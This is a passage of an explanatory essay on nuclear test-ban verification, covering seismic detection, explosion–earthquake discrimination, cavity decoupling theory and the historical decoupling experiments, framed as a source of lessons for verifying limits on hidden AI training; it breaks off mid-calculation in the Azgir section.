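# How states might hide nuclear tests, how monitors responded, and what this suggests about hidden AI training

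## What a test ban forbids and how explosions are detected

Test-ban evasion means setting off a nuclear explosion in breach of a treaty so that other states either don't notice it or can't prove what it was. Scientists and governments have studied the problem since the late 1950s, partly to judge whether a ban was worth signing and partly to decide what sensors it would need. A similar problem would arise under an agreement to limit the training of powerful AI models, because a state could train them on undeclared chips. Test-ban researchers have spent several decades modelling in advance how a state might cheat, and work on AI agreements can draw on their experience.

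The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its parties to test in the atmosphere, in space or under water, but leaves underground testing legal. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, forbids underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases; a kiloton, or kt, equals a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kt.) The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, or CTBT, bans all nuclear explosions, however small, everywhere. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), from the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that prepares the treaty's verification. The treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by all 44 states listed in its second annex, and nine of those ratifications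 are missing. The news outlet Rudaw lists the nine states as the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The treaty provides four means of verification, but only the network of sensors works today. The other three, including on-site inspection, stay dormant until the treaty enters into force. Until then, no state can demand an inspection of a suspicious site, which under the treaty could cover at most 1,000 square kilometres. The CTBTO still rehearses inspections, and the broadcaster NBC Namibia reported plans for a large exercise in that country from 10 October to 20 November 2026. The norm against testing is also under strain. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia both threatened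 in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny.

The sensors belong to the International Monitoring System, or IMS. Its plan comprises 337 facilities, of which 308 were certified according to *High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly* (2026), by Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO. They detect seismic waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Fifty primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously. Another 120 auxiliary stations also record continuously, but the data centre retrieves their recordings only after the primary stations have detected an event. States also use their national technical means, meaning their own satellites, sensors and intelligence. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a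 technical assessment for the United States by the National Research Council, judges the American system more capable than the IMS. The American system can concentrate on countries of concern, while the IMS has to cover the globe evenly. But because the American system is secret, a government that wants to accuse another in public may be unable to show its best evidence.

### What an underground explosion sends out

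A state that cheated would most likely test underground. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) describes that environment as the best both for testing in secret and for learning how a weapon's components perform.

A nuclear device releases its energy in microseconds. *CTBT Monitoring Technical Challenges that Drive Research*, from the National Academies Press, describes how the surrounding rock vaporises and becomes a cavity full of gas at several million atmospheres. The gas expands and drives out a shock wave that melts and shatters the nearby rock. The shock weakens as it travels until, at a distance called the elastic radius, the rock returns to its original state after the wave passes. Beyond that distance the disturbance is an ordinary seismic wave, which carries only a small fraction of the explosion's energy.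 This happens in a coupled explosion, where the device is in close contact with the surrounding rock. Firing the device inside a large cavity weakens the waves, a scheme called decoupling.

An underground explosion can also leave traces above ground. Radioactive gases, mainly isotopes of xenon, can seep out through cracks for weeks or months. The shock can shake the surface hard enough to create sound waves in the air. If the ground later collapses into the cavity left by the explosion, it forms a crater that a satellite can photograph.

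### Detection, identification and attribution

Monitors do three jobs, and a cheater needs to defeat only one. Detection means picking signals out of the noise at several stations, grouping them as one event and working out where and when it occurred. Identification means establishing that the event was a nuclear explosion, and attribution means establishing who set it off. The CTBTO does the first job and helps with the second by screening out events that clearly look like earthquakes. The treaty leaves the final judgment on identification and attribution to the member states.

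Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear. When North Korea conducted its first test in October 2006, stations recorded an explosion of magnitude 4.1, and air samples taken two days later contained radioactive debris. The US Director of National Intelligence declared that the samples confirmed a nuclear test. The second test, in May 2009, produced a larger seismic signal, at magnitude 4.5, but nobody found radioactive debris, and the Director said only that North Korea had "probably" tested. North Korea had announced both tests. If it had denied the second, the case would have rested on seismology and intelligence, with no inspection to settle it.

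An underground test is usually easy to attribute because it takes place in some state's territory. Attribution is harder at sea, where a ship can leave, and harder still if one state tests its device on another's soil.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Earthquakes are the main events that monitors must distinguish from explosions. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4.0 worldwide, and the number grows roughly tenfold each time the threshold is lowered by one unit. Magnitude (mb) is a logarithmic measure of an event's size, which seismologists calculate from its P waves and correct for distance. An increase of one unit means ground motion ten times larger, and an increase of 0.3 units means ground motion about twice as large.

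P waves compress and stretch the rock along the direction in which they travel. S waves shear it from side to side. In typical crustal rock, P waves move at about 6 km per second and S waves at about 3.5, so at a station 600 km away the P wave arrives after 100 seconds and the S wave some 70 seconds later. An analyst can estimate the distance from that gap. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides and therefore makes mostly P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which makes strong S waves. Explosions also make some S waves, because the rock is uneven and the blast releases old stresses around the cavity.

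What a station can detect depends on its distance from the explosion. Teleseismic waves, which monitors record beyond roughly 1,600 to 2,000 km, travel deep into the Earth and lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km. They let the United States monitor Soviet tests from outside Soviet borders, and most monitoring before the 1990s relied on them. Regional waves, recorded at shorter distances, stay in the crust and the top of the mantle. They carry the high frequencies that small explosions produce, but the crust varies so much from place to place that analysts have to calibrate each region before they can interpret the signals properly. At the Soviet Semipalatinsk site, Western seismologists had documented most of the 340 underground tests from teleseismic signals. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives of regional recordings from Central Asia became available, and the National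 Academy of Sciences reports that they revealed 26 explosions that the distant stations had missed, most of them below a kiloton.

Many of the best stations are arrays, groups of 5 to 30 sensors spread over several square kilometres. A wave from a given direction crosses the sensors in a predictable order. If a computer shifts each sensor's recording by the right fraction of a second and adds the recordings together, the wave is reinforced and the local noise partly cancels. With 25 sensors and independent noise at each, this makes the signal five times larger relative to the noise. The shifts that best align the wave also give the direction of its source.

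The older of the two main methods for identifying an explosion compares the magnitude of its body waves, mb, with that of its surface waves, Ms. The surface waves used have periods of around 20 seconds and travel along the outside of the Earth. A shallow earthquake produces larger surface waves than an explosion with the same mb, so an event with high mb and low Ms is suspicious. The method worked well for large, distant explosions. In small events, the surface waves are too weak to distinguish from background noise, and the National Research Council notes that even North Korea's first two nuclear tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes this way than earlier explosions had been.

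Seismologists therefore identify small explosions using the P/S ratio, which is the amplitude of the P waves divided by that of the S waves at high frequencies, often 6 to 8 cycles per second. The ratio is higher for explosions than for earthquakes. It clearly distinguished North Korea's tests from nearby earthquakes. This included the 2006 test, which yielded less than a kiloton and took place where no one had tested before. However, rock along the waves' path can absorb the S waves and make an earthquake look like an explosion. For this reason, a recording in Pakistan of an earthquake in Kyrgyzstan looks much like the same station's recording of India's 1998 test. Seismologists used many other earthquakes to map how strongly each part of the crust absorbs waves. After they corrected for this absorption, the ratio distinguished the Indian test from earthquakes. Such maps are less reliable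 in regions with few past earthquakes and few stations.

Depth also helps distinguish earthquakes from explosions. Nobody drills a test shaft 10 km deep, so an event clearly below that depth is almost certainly natural. The first movement of the ground is another clue, because an explosion pushes the ground up at every station, whereas an earthquake pushes it up at some and pulls it down at others. In March 2003, the usual teleseismic methods could not identify a magnitude 4.3 event near the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Special studies combined five kinds of evidence, including the P/S ratio and a clear downward first movement at Urumqi, and concluded that it was an earthquake. Such hard cases have come up at most once or twice a year.

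### Matching a weak signal to an earlier one

A standard detector compares the average strength of the ground motion over the last moment with the average over a longer stretch, and flags a signal when the ratio passes a set level. It misses signals that are no stronger than the noise. In December 1995, analysts at the prototype of the CTBTO's data centre had to add by hand about 30 per cent of the detections they used to locate events.

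Waveform correlation uses more of the information in the recording. Two events at nearly the same spot, with similar sources, send waves through the same rock to the same station, and the resulting traces have nearly the same wiggles even if one is far smaller. The method works as follows:

1. Analysts take the recording of an earlier, well-located event at one station. This is the template.
2. A computer lays the template over the continuous recording from that station, starting at a given moment, multiplies the two sample by sample and adds up the products.
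3. It divides the sum by the overall strength of both traces, so that the result measures likeness of shape and ignores size.
4. It moves the template along by one sample and repeats.
5. When the result rises well above its usual level, the computer declares a detection.

With s for the template and x for the continuous recording, the quantity at time t is

C(t) = Σ s(i) x(t+i) / √[ Σ s(i)² × Σ x(t+i)² ]

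The correlation coefficient equals 1 for a perfect match and is close to zero in noise, where positive and negative products cancel. A faint copy of the template adds a little to the sum at almost every sample, so over a long template even a modest value can stand out. Analysts can also use a match to infer roughly where the new event was and what kind of source produced it, because only an event near the old one would look so similar. Comparing the sizes of the two signals gives a relative yield. North Korea's 2009 test, for example, looked like the 2006 one scaled up by a factor of about four to six, and the similarity let several groups place the two within about two and a half kilometres of each other.

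Correlation works best at an old test site, where templates exist, and is of little use for detecting a first test at a new site.

### From magnitude to yield

To turn a magnitude into a yield, the National Research Council uses

mb = 4.45 + B log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield of a coupled explosion in kilotons. The constant 4.45 fits hard rock in places that transmit P waves well, such as Lop Nur and Semipalatinsk. For tests above about a kiloton, B is 0.75, because testers buried larger devices deeper and the magnitude therefore grew more slowly with yield. For events below about magnitude 4 the committee takes B as 1.0, on the reasoning that nobody would bury a tiny test at the shallow depth that 0.75 implies.

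For 1 kt the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45 whatever the value of B. For 0.1 kt the logarithm is −1, so the magnitude is 3.45 if B is 1.0. At the Nevada test site, where the mantle absorbs more of the P waves, the constant is 4.05, and the same two explosions would register 4.05 and 3.05. A monitor who misjudges the constant by that 0.4 difference gets the yield of a small test wrong by a factor of 2.5. B is also uncertain, because few calibrated tests exist below a kiloton.

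### How small a test the monitors can find

Published detection thresholds differ by a factor of up to a hundred. All the yields below are for coupled explosions.

| Network and area | Magnitude (mb) | Yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS, public figure for 2026 | none given | about 500 tons | CTBTO |
| IMS primary stations in 2007, whole world | 3.8 | 220 tons; 560 in absorbing rock | National Research Council |
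| The same stations, for Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tons; 220 in absorbing rock | National Research Council |
| Regional stations around Lop Nur | 2.8 | about 20 tons | National Research Council |
| Nordic arrays watching Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site | 2.0 to 2.5 | 5 to 15 tons | National Research Council |

According to Floyd, the treaty's designers aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tons, so the CTBTO's figure of 500 tons is already an improvement. It is also cautious, because it has to hold worldwide, including in the places with the worst coverage and the most absorbing rock. The 2012 report calculated a similar figure, 560 tons, for those conditions. The figures for Lop Nur and Novaya Zemlya apply to two of the places that monitors watch most closely, and they rely on stations that the IMS lacks or cannot fully use. For example, the array on Spitsbergen is usually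 the most sensitive to events at Novaya Zemlya, but it is an auxiliary station, so the IMS uses its data only after other stations have detected something.

The figures also measure different things. The 2012 report's detection threshold is the size at which an event has a 90 per cent probability of being picked up by at least three stations, enough to locate it. The CTBTO (2026) described 500 tons as the level at which it can identify events "consistent with nuclear test explosions". Its stations also record smaller events, including two in June 2020 that are now in dispute. The CTBTO said it could not determine the cause of those two from the IMS data. The 2012 committee expected identification to work down to about the detection threshold in many regions, but it wanted more research on regions where S waves die out quickly. Floyd told reporters in April 2026 that the CTBTO was "way less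 confident" below 500 tons, according to Rudaw. The low regional figures are therefore best read as what good analysts can achieve at a known site using data from every open station. A state that cheats by testing elsewhere faces a threshold somewhere between those figures and 500 tons.

A test just below the 90 per cent detection threshold still carries a large risk of discovery. For Novaya Zemlya, the National Research Council estimated that a state willing to accept only a 10 per cent chance of detection would have to cut its yield by a further factor of about 2.5, to between 2 and 6 tons for a coupled test.

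To hide an underground test, a state has to keep its seismic waves below the background noise or make them pass for something else. It also has to contain the gases and particles, keep the airborne sound faint and avoid leaving a crater. Both before and after the test, it has to conceal the drilling or tunnelling, the instruments and the testers' messages. In 1977 Soviet officials alerted Washington to what looked like South African preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence had missed them, and South Africa never carried out the test.

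## How an underground cavity muffles an explosion

The idea of muffling a nuclear test in a cavity grew out of the first attempt to design a monitoring network. In July and August 1958, scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (Scoville, 1959) reports that they agreed on a control system of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. The stations would be about 1,000 km apart in earthquake regions and up to 1,700 km apart in quieter parts of the continents. The scientists expected the system to identify at least 90 per cent of seismic events as large as a 5 kt explosion. It would also detect 1 kt underground explosions, but could distinguish only a few of them from earthquakes. Inspectors would visit the sites of unexplained events, perhaps a hundred times a year.

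These estimates rested largely on one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7 kt Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. In October 1958 the United States fired several more, and the new recordings suggested that Rainier's magnitude was 4.06 rather than 4.25. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, even this slight correction meant that many more earthquakes would resemble a test of a given yield. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the negotiations, report that the estimated number of unidentified earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more rose from 20–100 a year to 1,500, which better equipment might reduce to 300. When the United States presented the new data in Geneva in January 1959, the Soviet delegate accused the West of trying to undermine the talks.

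Meanwhile Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, was looking for more fundamental weaknesses in the Geneva system. Teller opposed a test ban and distrusted the Soviet Union. He asked scientists at Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, how a clever violator might escape detection. Their early suggestions, which included a porous container like an eggshell and a container that would expand like a lung, seemed impractical. Then Albert Latter of RAND reconsidered firing the device in a cavity, which the 1958 experts had already discussed. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, had told them that a cavity would not muffle the seismic signal. Latter concluded that it would if it was large enough for the surrounding rock to remain elastic, meaning that the rock would spring back to its original shape. He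 presented the argument to the President's Science Advisory Committee in January 1959, and the members, including Bethe, immediately accepted it in general terms.

Latter, R. E. LeLevier, E. A. Martinelli and W. G. McMillan set out the theory in RAND report R-348, *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, dated 30 March 1959. The government kept the theory secret until October and released it to the public only in December, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Jacobson and Stein argue that the secrecy damaged the American debate. Critics of a ban who worried mainly about cavities had to argue in public from the October 1958 recordings, and supporters could not answer the objection about cavities because they had not heard it.

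A government panel on seismology, chaired by Lloyd Berkner, also examined the theory in March 1959 and invited Latter to present it. The theory came from opponents of a test ban, but Bethe, a panel member and the ban's leading scientific supporter, had checked it. Latter estimated that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of 300, and Bethe estimated 700. The findings that the government published in June mentioned only a factor of "ten or more", which Jacobson and Stein call grossly misleading. A fuller text, which Berkner sent to the president's science adviser in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, added that a much greater reduction was possible in principle.

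### The dispute in Geneva

According to the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, British and American scientists had concluded by September 1959 that the "large hole" might defeat the Geneva system, and that this seemed inevitable unless experiments contradicted the theory. The only technical remedy they knew was to add unmanned stations between the manned ones. They advised against raising this in Geneva yet, because it might weaken the case for the manned stations. They also expected intelligence agencies to be more likely to notice the construction of a large cavity than most other preparations.

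In late 1959, Bethe and Latter presented the theory to a technical working group that the Soviet side had agreed to. Bethe had to admit that his calculations of the previous year were "not correct". He later wrote that he felt "deeply embarrassed", because the presentation implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. He recalled that they "seemed stunned". Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, first questioned whether the subject was on the agenda. He then compared Latter's contribution to a book Latter had written with Teller, which had warned that a ban might well lead to secret Soviet tests.

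According to Jacobson and Stein, the Soviet scientists first tried to refute the theory, then conceded that it was valid on paper but maintained that nobody had shown it would work in practice. This objection had some merit, because the only experiments presented to the group were British ones with small charges of TNT. *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* gives a harsher account, in which the Soviet scientists accepted the large reduction in private and denied it in the formal sessions. Brown was a senior Livermore scientist who wanted the United States to resume testing, and he was writing to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, so he was not a neutral witness. Both accounts agree that the Soviet side gave up its objection to the physics.

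The working group dispersed on 18 December without agreeing on the effectiveness of the control system or on which events should trigger an inspection. Eleven days later President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, acknowledged that a state might be able to camouflage some underground explosions, but argued that the world would condemn a violator. On 11 February the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests only above a certain threshold, and suggested magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union rejected this because it wanted a ban on all tests.

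The United States retreated from a complete ban partly because of decoupling, but also because its scientists had lost confidence that they could tell small explosions from earthquakes and that inspectors could find a test buried deep underground. Better seismometers at the planned stations might have made it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes, but a cavity might remove the signal itself.

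### Why a large cavity weakens the waves

The shock wave from a coupled explosion melts and crushes the nearby rock and pushes more distant rock outwards. Part of this displacement is permanent. At Rainier, instruments 110 metres from the device recorded a displacement of 15 cm. The sudden outward push over such a large volume of rock produces the strong low-frequency waves that distant stations record.

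In a large cavity, the same energy first heats the gas between the device and the wall. The pressure rises to roughly a hundred atmospheres instead of millions. The wall moves outwards slightly, and the rock behind it stretches without breaking or flowing. The National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012) calls an explosion fully decoupled when it stresses none of the rock beyond its elastic limit. A fully decoupled explosion still sends out seismic waves because the wall moves.

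The pressure depends on the energy and the space available to it. For an explosion with energy W in a cavity of volume V, the pressure after the gas has settled is roughly

p = (γ − 1) W / V

where γ describes how the gas responds to heating. The Berkner panel's figures imply a value of about 0.18 for γ − 1. In other words, doubling the volume halves the pressure.

### How large the cavity has to be

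Latter's rule for the permissible pressure, now known as the Latter criterion, is

p ≤ ½ ρgh

where ρ is the average density of the rock, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth of the cavity. The product ρgh is the pressure that the weight of the overlying rock exerts at that depth. The explosion may therefore press on the wall with at most half that pressure.

Most rock withstands squeezing well but cracks easily when pulled apart. The weight of the rock above squeezes the rock around a cavity, while the gas inside pushes outwards and tends to stretch it. As long as the gas pressure stays well below the overburden pressure, the rock stays compressed. Latter also had to allow for the brief shock that hits the wall and rebounds before the pressure evens out, because it strains the rock more than the steady pressure that follows.

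Overburden pressure increases by about one atmosphere for every five metres of depth, so at 1 km it is about 200 atmospheres and the criterion permits 100. The permitted pressure determines how large the cavity must be. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) reports that R-348 stipulated 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton for salt at about that depth, which is the volume of a sphere with a radius of about 26 metres. The Berkner panel assumed a permissible pressure of only 50 atmospheres and so arrived at about twice the volume, 150,000 cubic metres.

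The required cavity volume is proportional to the yield and, for rock of the same density, inversely proportional to the depth. At a given depth, the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. A 10 kt explosion at 1 km needs 700,000 cubic metres, ten times the volume for a 1 kt explosion at the same depth. A spherical cavity of that volume is about 110 metres across, a little more than twice as wide as the one for 1 kt. In 1959, many scientists who accepted the theory doubted that anyone could excavate such a large space.

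The criterion appears to be stricter than necessary, at least in salt. The National Research Council reports that an American nuclear explosion in 1966 reached 1.8 times the permitted pressure and was still almost fully decoupled.

### Why a still larger cavity gains nothing

One might expect the signal to keep shrinking as the cavity grows and the pressure falls. It does not, because the lower pressure acts on a larger wall. In elastic rock, a steady pressure p inside a spherical cavity of radius a displaces the rock at distance r by

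u = p a³ / (4 μ r²)

where μ measures how strongly the rock resists shearing. Since the volume V is 4πa³/3, substituting the earlier expression for p gives

u = 3 (γ − 1) W / (16 π μ r²)

Once the rock behaves elastically, the displacement at a given distance depends on the energy of the explosion and the properties of the gas and the rock, but not on the cavity's radius. Berkner and his colleagues found the same result for the seismic signal at frequencies below the cavity's characteristic frequency.

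The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a cavity could muffle an explosion. For Rainier's yield of 1.7 kt, and the panel's assumed density and sound speed for hard rock, it gives a displacement of about 0.4 mm at 110 metres. The measured displacement was 15 cm, nearly 400 times larger. This ratio is between Latter's 300 and Bethe's 700.

### What the factor of 300 compared

The decoupling factor is the seismic amplitude of a coupled explosion divided by that of an explosion of the same yield in a cavity, so it depends on which coupled explosion is used for comparison. Latter's factor of 300 compared an explosion in a cavity in salt or hard rock with a coupled explosion in Nevada tuff, the soft volcanic rock in which the Americans had fired Rainier. Tuff was a reasonable choice in 1959 because the experts had used Rainier to estimate what the Geneva system could detect.

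But the factor of 300 combined two effects. Experiments with conventional explosives soon indicated a factor of about 120 when the cavity explosion and the coupled one were both in salt. Latter attributed the difference to the rock, arguing that a coupled explosion in salt would produce a signal two or three times weaker than one in tuff. On that account, the cavity weakens the signal by a factor of 120 and the change of rock by a factor of about 2.5, which together make 300. A tester could get the reduction from the rock without building a cavity. Someone who calibrates a monitoring network on explosions in salt and then applies the factor of 300 counts the effect of the rock twice. More recent discussions mostly use a factor of about 70, from the American nuclear explosion of 1966.

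The early predictions also depended on assumptions about rock that nobody had tested. If the cavity wall contained cracks that the gas could force open, the cavity would expand much further and the signal would grow. The Berkner panel said it was entirely ignorant of how common such cracks were. It also had not calculated the long-period surface waves, and it could not explain why the theory predicted a ground shock some 30 times weaker than instruments recorded from explosions in the open air. The panel therefore recommended experiments with conventional explosives, followed by full-scale nuclear ones.

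### What a muffled explosion looks like to a monitor

A monitor who records a muffled explosion sees what appears to be a much smaller coupled one. Dividing the yield by the decoupling factor gives its apparent size. For a fully decoupled explosion of 10 kt and a factor of 70,

10,000 tons / 70 ≈ 143 tons

which the National Research Council rounds to 150 tons. By the same method, 1 kt would look like about 15 tons.

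This calculation assumes that the amplitude of the low-frequency waves is proportional to the yield, so one seventieth of the amplitude means one seventieth of the yield. Latter, Martinelli and Teller (1959) found in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions* that distant recordings approximately fitted this rule. In the previous section's magnitude formula, mb = 4.45 + B log₁₀ Y, the rule corresponds to a slope B of 1.0, but the council uses 0.75 for explosions above about a kiloton. Dividing the amplitude by 70 lowers the magnitude by 1.85 with either slope, but the apparent yield depends considerably on which slope is used.

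| Slope B | Magnitude of coupled 10 kt | Magnitude after decoupling by 70 | Apparent coupled yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 at all yields | 5.45 | 3.60 | about 140 tons |
| 0.75 above 1 kt, 1.0 below | 5.20 | 3.35 | about 80 tons |
| 0.75 at all yields | 5.20 | 3.35 | about 35 tons |

The middle row follows the council's practice and agrees well with the magnitude of 3.4 that the council derives from two Soviet explosions in salt for a fully decoupled 10 kt explosion. In 2007, the primary stations of the IMS had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an event of that magnitude in Asia, Europe or North Africa. Magnitude is therefore the safer quantity for a monitor to compare with a detection threshold. The popular figure of 150 tons is convenient, but it makes a muffled explosion look larger than the council's formula would.

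The same arithmetic gave a far more alarming result in 1959. The Berkner panel assumed that the Geneva network could detect explosions of 5 kt and applied Bethe's factor of 700, which meant that a cavity could in principle hide a 3.5-megaton test. The panel added that the size and cost of the hole would make such a test very difficult.

### Why the muffling shrinks at high frequency

The factors of 70, 300 and 700 all apply to low-frequency waves. The Geneva network would have depended on these waves because its stations had to detect explosions from more than 2,000 km away, where they could easily receive only frequencies below about 1 Hz (one cycle per second). A cavity weakens high-frequency waves much less, which is seismologists' main answer to decoupling.

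An explosion radiates at nearly constant strength up to its corner frequency, above which the signal weakens. Larger sources have lower corner frequencies. A coupled explosion damages a large volume of rock around it, and a source that large produces high-frequency waves poorly. A decoupled explosion leaves the rock intact, so the source is little larger than the cavity and the signal doesn't weaken until higher frequencies.

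The National Research Council illustrates this with calculated signals from two 10 kt explosions. The corner frequency is 2 Hz for the coupled explosion and 12.5 Hz for the fully decoupled one. Below 2 Hz, both signals are roughly level and the coupled one is about 70 times stronger. Between 2 and 12.5 Hz, the coupled signal falls while the decoupled one stays nearly level, so the decoupling factor shrinks to only about 15 near 10 Hz. Smaller explosions have higher corner frequencies, so the gap narrows at higher frequencies. For 1 kt, the factor drops to 30 at about 15 Hz and to 10 at about 25 Hz.

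The Berkner panel had already noticed the effect in 1959. It calculated that Bethe's factor of 700 would fall to 350 for a 1 kt explosion recorded at around 10 Hz, and that a network of auxiliary stations 170 km apart could exploit this. *An evaluation of seismic decoupling and underground nuclear test monitoring* (Evernden, Archambeau and Cranswick, 1986) developed the idea into a full monitoring proposal, which used waves of around 30 Hz both to detect small explosions and to distinguish them from earthquakes. Identification depended on a contested model of earthquakes, in which their P waves weaken faster with rising frequency than those of explosions. If the two weaken at the same rate, as another standard model predicts, high frequencies are much less useful for identification, though they may still help with detection.

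Recordings support the claim that decoupling is weaker at high frequencies. *Studies in decoupling*, a technical report covering 1985 to 1987, compared the American explosion of 1966 with the coupled one that had created its cavity. Instruments 16 to 32 km away showed less decoupling at higher frequencies, which confirmed an earlier analysis. The waves had lost little of their high-frequency energy to the rock over that distance, but they would lose more on the way to a monitoring station, which would usually be hundreds of kilometres away.

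How far these waves travel depends on the crust. According to the National Research Council, regional stations often record frequencies up to 20 Hz where the rock transmits waves efficiently. Such areas include most of Russia, the areas around the Chinese and Indian test sites, and all of North Korea. Where the crust absorbs high frequencies, or where no station is within regional distance, a monitor must rely on the low frequencies that a cavity muffles best.

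Up to about 8 Hz, a muffled 10 kt explosion would look much like a coupled explosion of 150 tons. That is the corner frequency of the coupled explosion if corner frequency varies inversely with the cube root of the yield, as seismologists usually assume. The muffled explosion would be noticeably stronger only above that frequency, so a decoupling factor of 15 at 10 Hz does not mean that it would look like a coupled explosion of 670 tons. Much of the practical gain therefore comes from having stations close enough to record small explosions of any kind. The council similarly notes that a network able to detect a coupled explosion of 15 tons can detect a fully decoupled one of 1 kt without relying on frequencies above the corner. It considers this possible at Novaya Zemlya. In north-eastern China, stations have recorded chemical explosions of only one or two tons from about 300 km away.

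## What decoupling experiments measured

The United States ran the experiments the Berkner panel had recommended, starting with chemical explosives. Only two nuclear explosions, one American and one Soviet, have given a reasonably firm decoupling factor. Most of the other evidence comes from much smaller chemical explosions.

### Chemical charges in salt

The first series, Cowboy, took place in 1959 and used two spherical cavities in salt, about 240 metres below the surface. One was 12 feet (3.7 metres) across and the other 30 feet (9.1 metres). The charges ranged from 20 to 2,000 pounds (9 to 907 kg).

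The main purpose was to check the theory, and the factor of 120 described in the previous section provided that check. Latter also wanted to know what would happen in an overdriven cavity, one so small for the explosion that its walls deform permanently. The theory was hard to apply to that case. One conjecture was that decoupling would be all or nothing, disappearing once the rock passed its elastic limit.

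A 1,000-pound charge in the smaller cavity produced a pressure about 15 times the limit at which the salt would stay elastic, but the decoupling factor fell only from 120 to about 30. The damage was so slight that the team used the cavity again for a 2,000-pound charge, and the factor fell to 15.

Latter concluded that a violator could fire 20 kt in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kt without the Geneva system detecting it, and added that cavities of that size already existed. Relative to a coupled explosion in tuff, the decoupling factors of 30 and 15 became about 75 and 35, so 20 kt would produce a signal like that of a coupled explosion of roughly 270 to 570 tons, below the Geneva system's limit of about 1 kt. Latter also thought that nuclear explosions would probably decouple at least as well as chemical ones in overdriven cavities, because the first shock strains the wall most, and in a nuclear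 explosion it ends before the cavity can fully respond.

This argument was weak on depth, because Cowboy's cavities were shallow and a violator would probably want one about a kilometre down. *The Effect of Plasticity on Decoupling of Underground Explosions*, another RAND memorandum, by Mathews and McMillan, examined the difference. It put the highest pressure in Cowboy at five times the overburden pressure, or about 250 atmospheres at Cowboy's depth. That barely exceeds what salt can bear elastically, so the memorandum attributed the loss of decoupling mainly to cracks. At one kilometre, five times the overburden pressure is 1,000 atmospheres. Salt flows under that load and passes pressure outwards almost as a liquid does, which can produce large movements far from the cavity.

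How much this matters depends on how quickly salt stiffens as it deforms. For a cavity a kilometre deep at five times the overburden pressure, Mathews and McMillan calculated that decoupling would worsen by a factor of 2.8 if the salt stiffened strongly and 8.2 if it stiffened weakly. In Cowboy, it had worsened by a factor of about 10. They therefore expected a deep overdriven cavity in salt to muffle an explosion at least as well as Cowboy's had. However, their calculation left out the effect of the first shock on the salt, and they asked for better measurements of how salt deforms.

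### The first nuclear explosion in a cavity

The nuclear experiments belonged to Vela Uniform, the American research programme on detecting underground explosions. In 1964 the United States fired Salmon, a coupled explosion of 5.3 kt, in a salt dome in Mississippi. It left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. In 1966 the United States fired Sterling, an explosion of 0.38 kt, inside that cavity.

Just before the shot, a computer calculation gave a decoupling factor of about 125, close to Cowboy's result. According to the National Research Council, the measured factor was about 72, with an uncertainty of 8. The signal was therefore about 1.7 times as strong as calculated, or a quarter of a magnitude unit larger. A tester could probably tolerate an error of that size, and the experiment confirmed that decoupling works for a real nuclear device.

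Specialists disagree about whether Sterling was fully decoupled. If it was not, a larger cavity might muffle an explosion by a factor of more than 70. Adushkin, in a Russian account, states that Sterling was not fully decoupled. The council relies instead on a 1990 reanalysis by Denny and Goodman, who concluded that the explosion was nearly fully decoupled and that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor above about 70. Their results leave some room for doubt, because they found that the salt had behaved inelastically out to about 80 metres, nearly five times the cavity's radius. But the shock from Salmon had already passed through that salt, so it may not have behaved like undisturbed salt.

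People debating evasion often apply Sterling's factor of 70 to far larger explosions. The council objects in particular to the claim that a cavity could hide a 70 kt test from the CTBT's monitors by making it look like a 1 kt test. It considers it impossible to fully decouple a 70 kt explosion, and the IMS would detect a 1 kt signal anyway.

### A much larger explosion at Azgir

The Soviet Union provided the only good measurement at several kilotons. On 22 December 1971 it set off a coupled explosion of 64 kt in a salt dome at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The explosion left a nearly spherical cavity about 75 metres across, at a depth of almost a kilometre. On 29 March 1976 it fired a device of 8 to 10 kt, more than 20 times Sterling's yield, inside the cavity.

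The 1971 explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and the 1976 one 4.06, so the second signal was 100 times weaker. Part of that difference arose because the first device was 6.4 to 8 times as powerful. To isolate the cavity's effect, seismologists estimate how strong a signal a coupled explosion of 8 to 10 kt would have produced at the same place. *Seismic efficiency of decoupled nuclear explosions* (Adushkin, Kitov and colleagues, 1993) used this approach with recordings from local, regional and teleseismic distances.

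If amplitude is proportional to yield, the calculation is short:

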